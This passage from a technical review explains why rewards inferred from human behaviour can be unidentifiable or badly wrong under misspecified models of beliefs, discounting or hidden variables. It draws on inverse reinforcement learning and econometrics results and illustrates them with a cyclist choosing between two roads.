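Modeling a person's beliefs and biases lets a method find the right explanation, but also gives it more wrong ones to choose from. In the café example, an observer who assumes everyone knows the café is closed infers a 14% probability that the person wanted the café, while an observer who assumes nobody knows infers 75%.

More data of the same kind may not help. Suppose an observer records thousands of people and finds that 51.5% make the trip. This is the expected share if half of them want the café and 80% don't know it has closed, but also if 36% want the café and nobody knows, or if everyone wants the café and 55% don't know. Baker and colleagues call the problem "fundamentally ill-posed". Their example is Harold, who finds the library locked on a Sunday. He may have believed it was open, or he may have needed a book so badly that he went on the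 slim chance that it was.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example with 10 states and 3 actions. The policy contains only 20 independent numbers, too few to determine the 321 that make up the discount factor, the rewards and the person's beliefs about what each action does. Economists usually remove most of these unknowns by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and it fails in the café example.

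Discounting causes a similar problem. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that any combination of present bias and ordinary discounting can explain a person's choices perfectly, given suitable rewards. Assuming that certain changes in circumstances don't affect immediate rewards usually leaves only a few possible combinations. Even then, the data mostly determine the product of the present-bias and ordinary discount factors, and estimates of each factor are imprecise.

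By contrast, *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) proves that for a sophisticated person facing a deadline, changes in choices over time can determine the rewards and both discount factors. Abbring and colleagues' negative result lets the reward for an action differ freely from one period to the next, so a positive result has to restrict this variation in some way.

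Even when we know someone's discount rate, their choices may not show what would serve them best. Suppose someone with k = 1 takes a reward of 1.5 now instead of an option that pays 2 at the next step, which they value at 1. They would make the same choice if that option paid 1 immediately. An adviser who ignores delay should recommend the option if it pays 2 later, but not if it pays 1 now. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that the behaviour of someone who doesn't discount exponentially may reveal too little about the reward to identify the right policy.

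Choosing the model that predicts behaviour most accurately can lead to the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but small errors elsewhere in the model could bring its accuracy below 99%.

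Separating beliefs or biases from values therefore takes assumptions or evidence beyond the behaviour itself. One way is to study behaviour for which the rewards are already known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers could infer what servers believed about their chances because they could safely assume that the servers wanted to win. Reddy and colleagues' tasks with known rewards serve the same purpose.

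To detect present bias, Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for people who deliberately restrict their own future choices, for example by locking away savings. A person with consistent preferences has little reason to do this. Beth's detour around the doughnut shop is similar evidence, if the observer can rule out that she was heading to the noodle shop.

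## How large the error in an inferred reward can be

A method that allows for false beliefs, impatience or learning still relies on a simplified model of people, so some of its assumptions will be wrong. Whether this matters depends on how much an error in the model changes the inferred reward. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved that a tiny error in the model can lead to a completely wrong reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found conditions under which a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward.

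### When a wrong model does no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. Let g be the function that describes the real person and f the one that the analyst assumes. A person with reward R* follows the policy g(R*). With unlimited recordings, the analyst finds a reward R_H for which the model predicts exactly that policy:

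f(R_H) = g(R*).

The mistake is harmless if every R_H that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. Whether two rewards count as equivalent depends on how the analyst will use the inferred reward. R_H and R* only need to have the same optimal policies if the analyst will train a robot to act optimally, but they must meet the stricter requirement of ranking all policies in the same order if the analyst will have to choose between imperfect policies.

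| Assumed model | Mistakes that leave the optimal policies correct | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, as long as the best actions are the most frequent in every state and no action has zero probability | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

Suppose a person chooses between options worth 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts choice frequencies of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the actual frequencies are 50%, 10% and 40%, the inferred reward still ranks the best option first but swaps the other two. The maximum-entropy model is more prone to error because it includes the randomness of later choices in an action's value, so the most frequent action need not be the best one.

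### Wrong discount rates and wrong physics

None of the three models is robust to a mistake in the discount factor or the transition rule, however small. Skalse and Abate explain why with the example of a traveller who can go straight to a destination or stop on the way. Going straight has a reward of 1 and the steps to and from the stop have rewards of 0, so the traveller prefers to go straight. The traveller's discount factor is 0.98, but the analyst assumes it is 0.99.

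A reward of 198 for reaching the stop and −200 for leaving it would fit the traveller's behaviour equally well. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two are worth 198 − 0.99 × 200 = 0. With the correct factor of 0.98, they are worth 198 − 0.98 × 200 = 2, which is more than the reward for going straight, so a robot that plans with this inferred reward and the correct factor will make the stop. A robot that plans with 0.99 will go straight, because the error in its discount factor cancels the error in the reward.

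This error occurs only when rewards are about 200 times as large as the preference they reverse. If the analyst rules out rewards above 10 or below −10, the mistaken discount factor can change the comparison by at most 0.1, and the robot goes straight. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, but the analyst has to be sure that the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

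They also give an example of a wrong transition rule. On a slippery grid, a move right lands one square to the right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One person might value each outcome at 1, while another values landing straight to the right at −1 and landing on either diagonal at 2. Moving right is worth 1 on average to both, so they behave identically. An analyst who thinks the grid is not slippery will infer that both people like landing straight to the right. The same problem arises when the analyst knows the physics and the person is mistaken about it, as Reddy and colleagues' *Lunar Lander* players were.

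The behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically may not reveal the right policy. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment with a time limit. The only exception is when exponential and hyperbolic discounting give the next step the same weight. For someone with k = 1, this weight is 1/2, so the analyst would have to use a discount factor of 0.5.

### Opposite rewards from nearly identical behaviour

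To measure the size of an error, Skalse and Abate's 2024 papers use a distance between rewards called STARC, which takes three steps to calculate:

1. Replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only in ways that never affect the ranking of policies, such as an added constant.
2. Scale both results to length 1.
3. Halve the straight-line distance between them.

Two rewards have a distance of 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The loss from using the wrong reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance.

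By this measure, even an arbitrarily small mistake in the discount factor or the transition rule can produce an error of about 0.5. Skalse and Abate call rewards at this distance nearly orthogonal, meaning nearly unrelated, but by their formula orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart.

They also prove that no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward is robust to small changes in behaviour. Suppose a person values option A at 0.01 and option B at −0.01. With β = 1, they choose A 50.5% of the time. If a slight bias lowers this by one percentage point, to 49.5%, the analyst infers rewards of −0.01 for A and 0.01 for B, the reverse of the true values. After scaling, the true reward is (0.71, −0.71) and the inferred one is (−0.71, 0.71). These are 2 apart, so the STARC distance is 1, the largest possible.

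The mistake is trivial in absolute terms, because choosing the wrong option reduces the reward by only 0.02. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which are unlikely in practice. But requiring the reward function to have some minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because large rewards can still differ only slightly. Rewards of 10.01 and 9.99 lead to the same choices as 0.01 and −0.01.

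In this example, requiring a difference of at least 1 between the options would help, because the person would then choose the better option at least 73% of the time, and their behaviour would have to change by at least 46 percentage points to reverse the inference.

### Conditions that limit the error

Hong and colleagues describe a reward by a list of parameters, θ, and measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's prediction. They first show that, for any data set with continuous actions, it is possible to construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's prediction but for whom the inferred parameters are badly wrong.

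In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines which end of the range has the higher reward. The analyst sees the person pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, and the person vastly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. For the divergence to be as low as 0.01, the person can pick a number in that interval only about once in 2,000 tries. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice.

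Their positive result requires the log-probability of every action to curve downwards, at a rate of at least c, as θ changes. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. In that case

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) K,

where θ̂ is the inferred parameter, θ* is the true one, and K is the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits.

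This bound has a short proof when data are unlimited. When the model uses the true θ*, its average log-loss on the person's actions is exactly K above the lowest loss any model could achieve. The fitted θ̂ cannot do better than that lowest loss, so moving from θ̂ to θ* raises the loss by at most K. Because the loss curves upwards around θ̂, θ* can't be far from θ̂. Hong and colleagues assume that the condition holds for both the person's real behaviour and the model, but the proof still works if it holds only for the model.

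Suppose a person chooses between two options whose true difference in reward is 2.94, and the analyst knows that the difference lies between −3 and 3. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 then has c = 0.045 and predicts that the person chooses the better option 95% of the time. If the person chooses it 94% of the time, K is 0.001, the bound on the error is 0.21, and the actual error is 0.19. If the person spent half the session exploring and chose the better option 72.5% of the time, K is 0.27, the bound is 3.5, and the actual error is 1.97. A large mismatch therefore leaves a wide range of inferences possible.

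The bounds for specific biases are much looser. For a mistaken discount factor, Hong and colleagues prove that K is at most

2|A| R_max |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest possible reward. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this limit is 167, which is too high to be useful.

Hong and colleagues assume that only one value of θ fits the data, which is part of why they can prove a bound where Skalse and Abate find none. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases. They also criticise measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two rewards can be close by this measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. In the traveller's case, an analyst who knew that the steps to and from the stop have no reward would never consider 198 and −200. The disagreement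 is therefore largely about how much the analyst knows about the reward in advance.

### Tests with simulated and human players

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the analyst knew everything about the reward except one number. On three small grids, this number was the value of reaching a goal. Its true value was 3, and a safer stopping place was worth 1. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often they would slip or thought too little about the future. The error in the inferred value grew steadily with K. The size of the bias predicted the error less reliably, because the same bias changed behaviour more on some grids than on others.

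In *Lunar Lander*, the unknown number was the horizontal position of the landing pad. The results were similar for simulated players who misjudged the thrusters and for those whose training had stopped early. Hong and colleagues use the second group to represent people who are still learning.

Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers cloned a single policy from all the games and used it as the true human policy. The analyst's model was a mixture of this policy and a nearly optimal one. As the share of the human policy rose, the error in the inferred position fell, with no sign that a small remaining mistake in the model caused a large error in that position.

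This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence about people. Mixing in more of the correct answer is an unusually favourable way to improve a model, and at 100% the model is correct by construction. Real improvements might fix one bias and leave another. The cloned policy also averages over ten people and whatever they learned during the session, so it can't reproduce an individual player's memory or progress.

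The simulated beginners are similarly limited because they never improve while the analyst is watching. Giles and Chan's learner did improve, and an observer who ignored this could not identify the true reward.

Skalse (2025) brings the Oxford results together in a doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and considers it unrealistic to eliminate misspecification except possibly in very narrow domains. A game with one unknown number is an extremely narrow domain.

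### What the theorems imply about hidden variables

Hong and colleagues' theorems and most of Skalse and Abate's take a stationary Markov policy as input. For a demonstrator with a hidden variable, that input is the policy averaged over the variable, so any error in the inferred reward depends on how this average compares with the model's prediction.

Averaging is sometimes harmless. The walkers who never turn round often take the long way, but their averaged policy favours the nearer end. If they value both ends equally and would rather arrive sooner, heading for the nearer end is optimal, so the Boltzmann model still recovers the optimal policy.

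The ten-frame pause at the drawer has the opposite effect. The averaged policy waits ten times for every pull, so under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the inferred value of waiting is log 10 ≈ 2.3 higher than that of pulling. A robot that acted optimally on this reward would never open the drawer.

When the demonstrator is still learning, the inferred reward can rank policies wrongly even if the best action is the most frequent one in every state. Suppose two decisions matter equally, with a true reward difference of 2.94 between the options in each. If the person already knew the better option in one decision but spent half the session exploring the other, the inferred differences are 2.94 and 0.97. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the familiar decision matters about three times as much. Adjusting a single β can't correct this, because each decision needs a different value.

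Skalse and Abate's definition compares the inferred reward with one true reward, so it doesn't cover a person whose goals change, but their result about small changes in behaviour is still relevant. For example, a person might hold goal A for 51% of a session and goal B for the rest, and follow the current goal 95% of the time. They would then choose A in 50.9% of cases. If they held goal A for 49% of the session instead, this would fall to 49.1% and the inferred preference would reverse. The inferred reward is close to zero in both cases, even though the person always cares strongly about the outcome.

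If the record omits part of the world, such as a push latch, the analyst can get the transition rule wrong as well as the policy. Skalse and Abate leave partly observed and history-dependent environments to future work.

Skalse and Abate's paper on hyperbolic discounting goes further than their others by allowing policies to depend on the whole past. A resolute planner, one of the types it considers, sticks to the original plan even when their preferences have changed, so they may act differently in the same state at different times. They describe exactly which rewards fit the behaviour of naive and sophisticated planners, whose policies are stationary, but leave the resolute case open. A bound for people whose behaviour changes over time needs some assumption about how it changes, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues' bound for learners does.

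### Learning values and biases from the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that a learner with a wrong model of how people make decisions can't use behaviour alone to learn both the right model and what people want, even if it prefers simple explanations.

Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. They may be rational and prefer tea, or they may prefer coffee and always choose the opposite of what they want. They may also have no preference and follow a rule of choosing tea. All three explanations fit every observation, but a helpful assistant would offer tea in the first case and coffee in the second.

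Any behaviour can be explained by assuming that the person is perfectly rational and rewarded for doing exactly what they did, much as the reward log π fits any averaged policy. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the decision rule gives another perfect fit. A preference for simplicity doesn't rule out these explanations, because they require little more than a description of the behaviour. The true explanation is unlikely to be simpler, since it must include the person's real values and all their biases. Skalse and Abate describe such degenerate solutions as unavoidable when a method learns the reward and the behavioural model together and favours joint simplicity.

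Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried learning a person's biases and rewards in separate steps, using demonstrations from several similar tasks. This can work if the analyst already knows the rewards in some of the tasks, as in Reddy and colleagues' method. Adding more tasks isn't enough, because a person who always does the opposite of what they want could do so in every task. Assuming that people usually choose well would also rule out that explanation.

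These assumptions are weaker than those needed to specify every bias in advance, but learning the biases was still hard in practice. Hong and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues' conclusion that learning biases is difficult without prior knowledge, and Skalse and Abate report that the approach faced significant practical challenges. The method also assumes that the person has the same biases in every task, which may not be true of someone still learning.

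## Telling memory, changed goals, learning and missing information apart

Suppose a camera films a cyclist at the same junction on eight mornings. The cyclist takes road A on the first four and road B on the last four. The recorded state, a view of the junction, is identical every time. Each of the four kinds of hidden variable can explain the change of road.

| Explanation | What happened |
|---|---|
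| Memory | The cyclist is going to the station and, out of habit, takes each road four times before changing to the other |
| Changed goal | The cyclist wanted to go to the bakery on road A for four mornings, and has wanted to go to the library on road B since then |
| Learning | The cyclist wants to reach the station quickly and assumed that A was quicker, but four slow trips convinced them that B is |
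| Private information | The cyclist wants to reach the station quickly and A is normally quicker, but a sign outside the camera's view has announced that A is closed since the fifth morning |

Suppose that under each explanation the cyclist takes the favoured road with probability 95% and otherwise takes the other road by mistake. The record then has the same probability under all four explanations, 0.95⁸ or about 66%, so an analyst who thought one of them twice as likely as another before seeing the record should still think so afterwards.

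The record does count against the cyclist tossing a coin every morning, because coin tosses would produce it with a probability of only 0.4%. Even if the analyst didn't know in advance when the change would come, and gave equal probability to each of the seven possible moments and both directions, a single change of road would make the record about 13 times as likely as coin tosses would.

A ninth morning would help a little. The habit predicts A and the other explanations predict B, so another trip along B would lower the odds of the habit against each of the others by a factor of 19. But a slightly different habit, such as trying A four times and then staying with B, would still fit the record. De Paula and Tamer (2026) point out in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* that any model in which people choose at random each time has an exact equivalent in which each person follows a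 fixed list of choices. For any finite number of choices, the lists can be drawn so that every record is as likely as before. Data can therefore reject an explanation only if the analyst first restricts how a person's choices may be related over time.

### Past choices as causes or as clues

Economists have long studied part of this problem in unemployment, where people who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year. This may be because unemployment itself harms a person's later prospects, or because some people are more prone to unemployment. A temporary job scheme could have lasting benefits in the first case but might have none in the second. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first case true state dependence, meaning that an otherwise identical person without the past experience would behave differently now. In the second case,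 past experience is only a sign of unobserved heterogeneity, the unrecorded differences between people.

Heckman illustrates the possibilities with people who draw red and black balls from their own urns and put each ball back. If the urns have different contents, a person's past draws help predict the next one, even though drawing doesn't change the urn. If each red draw adds more red balls to the urn, past draws change the odds of future ones. If someone swaps a few balls at random after every draw, whatever its colour, the contents drift, so past draws are still informative but become less so as time passes.

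The cyclist's habit and lesson both resemble the urn that changes because of the draws, since the cyclist would have had no reason to change without the four trips along A. The new goal and the sign resemble the urn that drifts, since both would have appeared whichever road the cyclist had been taking. Even a perfect test for state dependence would therefore leave two possible explanations. Heckman lists habit, acquired skills and the fixed costs of starting work as possible sources of state dependence in employment. A tentative calculation attributed 49% of this state dependence to the effect of experience on wages, and the rest to all other sources combined.

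A population with two types of people shows how misleading past choices can be. Half the people take road A 90% of the time and the other half take it 10% of the time, and nobody has any memory. Among people who have just taken A, 90% are of the type that favours it, so the share who take A next time is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

Among people who have just taken B, it is 18%. An analyst who pooled everyone's choices would infer a strong habit even though no individual has one.

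A second population consists of identical people who do have a habit and repeat their previous choice 82% of the time. Records of two choices look exactly the same in both populations, but records of three differ.

| Three choices in a row | Two types without memory | Identical people with a habit |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 36.5% | 33.6% |
| A, A, B | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| A, B, A | 4.5% | 1.6% |

If the only explanation is lasting differences between people, a sequence's probability depends only on how many times the person takes each road, so A, A, B and A, B, A are equally likely. This can be tested even with the single cyclist. Four As and four Bs can occur in 70 orders, only two of which have a single change of road, so if order were irrelevant, a record with four of each would have a single change 2.9% of the time. De Paula and Tamer describe the general version of this test, which checks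 whether reordering periods with the same recorded state leaves the probabilities unchanged. They caution that when the test fails, it can't distinguish between state dependence, correlated random influences and a change in the person.

Passing the test does not rule out memory either. Suppose everyone draws from an urn that starts with one red and one black ball, and returns each ball along with another of the same colour. After four reds, the chance of a fifth is 5/6. Suppose instead that each person's urn never changes, and the share of red balls is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population. After four reds, the chance of a fifth is again 5/6. Any given record is equally likely in both populations, so, as Heckman notes, no amount of such data can tell them apart. This equivalence breaks down if red and black draws add different numbers of balls.

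### Removing lasting differences

Researchers can measure state dependence without knowing anyone's tastes by comparing different orders of the same choices. Suppose one household buys cola, cola, citrus, citrus and another buys cola, citrus, cola, citrus. If households have fixed tastes and no habits, and prices stay the same, each household is equally likely to produce either sequence. If buying a drink doubles the odds of choosing it over the other next time, the first sequence is four times as likely as the second, whatever the household's tastes.

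*Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (Dano, Honoré and Weidner, 2026) extends this idea to choices among several options with changing prices. The researchers applied it to 47,933 soft-drink purchases by 8,100 American households. In 59% of the purchases, the household chose the same category as the time before. When they ignored lasting differences in taste, a previous purchase of cola appeared to multiply the odds of buying it again by 4.6. Allowing for these differences reduced the factor to 1.15. The other categories showed similar drops, while the estimated effect of price hardly changed.

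Most of what looked like habit was therefore probably taste. The method needs at least three purchases after the first one, and it assumes that each household's tastes stay fixed throughout. A household that switched to citrus drinks for the summer would break that assumption and could appear to have a habit.

In a study of married women's employment, Heckman allowed the unrecorded differences between women to fade over time. Among 332 women aged 30 to 44, the estimated effect of recent work on current work was 1.14 when the analysis ignored these differences and 0.12 when it allowed for them, too small to distinguish from zero. Among 198 women aged 45 to 59, some effect of past work remained. These results assume that past choices do not affect the unrecorded variables, which Heckman could not test. If women picked up unrecorded skills at work, the analysis would count part of the state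 dependence as heterogeneity.

### How many observations are enough

Later theorems show that records from many people can reveal much about a hidden variable. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, study populations with a few fixed types, where each person's choice also depends on their previous one. They give conditions under which six observations per person are enough to recover the types and their behaviour. Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, argue that these conditions don't quite suffice, because they don't guarantee that the types found among people who last chose A are matched correctly with those found among people who last chose B. They solve this problem with only four observations per person, provided the types behave differently enough. With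 two roads, four observations can distinguish at most two types, and eight can distinguish at most eight.

A demonstrator whose goal changes, or who learns, does not have a fixed type. In *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables*, Hu and Shum (2008) allow the hidden variable to change over time and to respond to earlier choices, as a worker's belief about which occupation suits them might. They prove that five observations per person are enough for identification, or four if the rules of change stay the same. The proof requires that the hidden variable's previous value have no direct effect on what the analyst now observes. It can also fail when the hidden variable is continuous and the record contains only discrete choices, as when a cyclist gradually gains confidence in road B but the record shows only whether they took A or B each time.

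The theorems need only four or five observations, but they assume that the analyst knows how often each sequence occurs in the whole population, which eight mornings from one cyclist can't establish. They also recover only how the hidden variable behaves. They might show that it has two values, changes rarely and doesn't respond to past choices, but that would fit both the new goal and the roadworks.

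### Tests on the recorded data

The simplest test is whether earlier states and actions improve predictions once the current state is known. Lazzati and colleagues reported a result of this type when they found that older observations predicted actions better than current ones. An improvement rules out a single stationary Markov policy with independent mistakes, but it doesn't single out memory, since all four explanations of the cyclist's record predict an improvement. Lasting differences between people would also cause an improvement in pooled data, so the analyst should at least include each person's identity as a model input. Finding no improvement is only weak evidence against these explanations if the data are scarce, and it can't rule out a hidden variable that changes at random at every step.

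*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) presents a related test, which uses data to look for violations of the Markov property in the environment rather than in the person's behavior. This test could detect the drawer's unrecorded push latch, but not an operator who alternates between handles.

Comparing sessions provides further evidence. If the cyclist repeats the same sequence of four As and four Bs every fortnight, permanent learning is an implausible explanation, because people rarely forget and relearn on a schedule. A habit would explain the repetition, but so would a regular errand or a road that closes every second week. If the cyclist instead starts the next session with B and stays with it, that rules out a habit that restarts each session. A lesson, a lasting change of goal or a sign that is still standing could still explain the choices.

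Adding a sensor, or a missing variable such as the water timer in the mouse maze, tests for private information directly. If a second camera films the sign, and earlier choices no longer improve predictions once the sign's status is known, the sign is enough to explain the pattern, though it may not be the cause. If the sign went up on the morning the cyclist began going to the library, the sign and the new destination would predict the change equally well, and only a record in which one changed without the other could separate them. If the sensor makes no difference, the cyclist may still have known something else that no camera recorded.

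### Changing the situation or asking

An experiment can distinguish between explanations that fit the recordings equally well. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin to decide which road each person takes first. In the two-type population, the groups sent along A and B then contain the same mixture of types, so half of each group will take A on the next trip. Without the coin toss, the shares were 82% after A and 18% after B. In the population with a habit, the shares would stay at 82% and 18% even with the coin toss. Random assignment therefore identifies state dependence without any assumption about how tastes are distributed.

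The experiment still does not separate habit from learning, because a person sent along a road also finds out how long it takes. Giving everyone accurate travel times beforehand would remove most of this learning but not the habit. People may also form weaker habits when they are told where to go than when they choose freely, in which case the experiment would underestimate ordinary habits.

Two changes to the cyclist's situation are enough to tell the four explanations apart. The table shows the cyclist's most likely choice on the ninth morning.

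| Situation on the ninth morning | Habit | New goal | Lesson | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | A | B | B | B |
| Road A is open and has no sign | A | B | B | A |
| The cyclist learns of repairs that make A quicker, but any sign stays up | A | B | A | B |

Each explanation has its own pattern of answers, but each cyclist has only one ninth morning. The experimenter therefore needs either several similar cyclists or one cyclist over a longer period, during which the habit would lead the cyclist to choose B again and a new lesson might replace the old one. The table also covers only these four explanations, and a cyclist with a new goal and an old habit would produce a mixture of patterns.

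Resetting the scene gives limited information because it doesn't reset the person. If the experimenter restores the junction to its exact state on the first morning and the cyclist goes back to A, something in the surroundings probably mattered, although a cyclist whose habit was due to bring them back to A would do the same. If the cyclist stays on B, the cause is probably something they now want, believe or remember.

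The easiest test is to ask the cyclist where they are going. An honest answer distinguishes the new goal from the other explanations. The experimenter could also ask hypothetical questions, such as how likely the cyclist would be to take A if it were open, or if both roads took equally long. De Paula and Tamer suggest checking such stated probabilities against a short series of real choices. If people who give a 70% chance of taking A do so on about 70% of occasions, their answers about other situations deserve more trust. But this check can't cover situations that never occur, and people may be unaware of their habits or invent a sensible reason for them. Even accurate predictions don't show which choices are mistakes, for the same reason that the behaviour of Armstrong and Mindermann's tea drinker could not reveal both values and biases.

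### The right response in each case

A stationary policy cloned from the eight mornings takes each road half the time, and a stationary reward fitted to them scores both roads equally. These results describe the cyclist with the habit fairly but are misleading for the other three.

| Explanation | A policy that copies the cyclist | A system that infers what the cyclist wants |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Take either road, or receive the last four choices as input if the alternation matters | Infer that the cyclist doesn't mind which road they take |
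| New goal | Receive the destination as input | Infer two goals and help the cyclist reach the library |
| Lesson | Copy only the last four mornings | Infer a constant wish for a quick trip and recommend B |
| Sign | Receive the sign as input, and take A when there is none | Infer a constant wish for a quick trip and recommend A once it reopens |

Some common remedies suit one cause and do harm under another. Training only on recent choices is right if the cyclist has learned something, but if the cause is the sign, it discards every example of what to do when the road is open. Giving a policy its past choices as input lets it reproduce the habit, but if the cause is the sign, the policy could keep taking B because it took B yesterday, long after the roadworks have ended. Splitting the record into two goals predicts the choices well in all four cases, but if the cyclist learned something,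 it would preserve a preference for road A when the cyclist had only held a mistaken belief.

An assistant doesn't need to know the cause to advise the cyclist on the ninth morning, because recommending B is right under three of the explanations and harmless under the habit. The cause matters when circumstances change. If the assistant learns that road A is open, it should recommend A if the cyclist chose B because of the sign, but not if the cyclist is going to the library or has found that B is quicker. Asking where the cyclist is going would show whether the library is the reason, and asking which road is normally quicker would distinguish the other two explanations.
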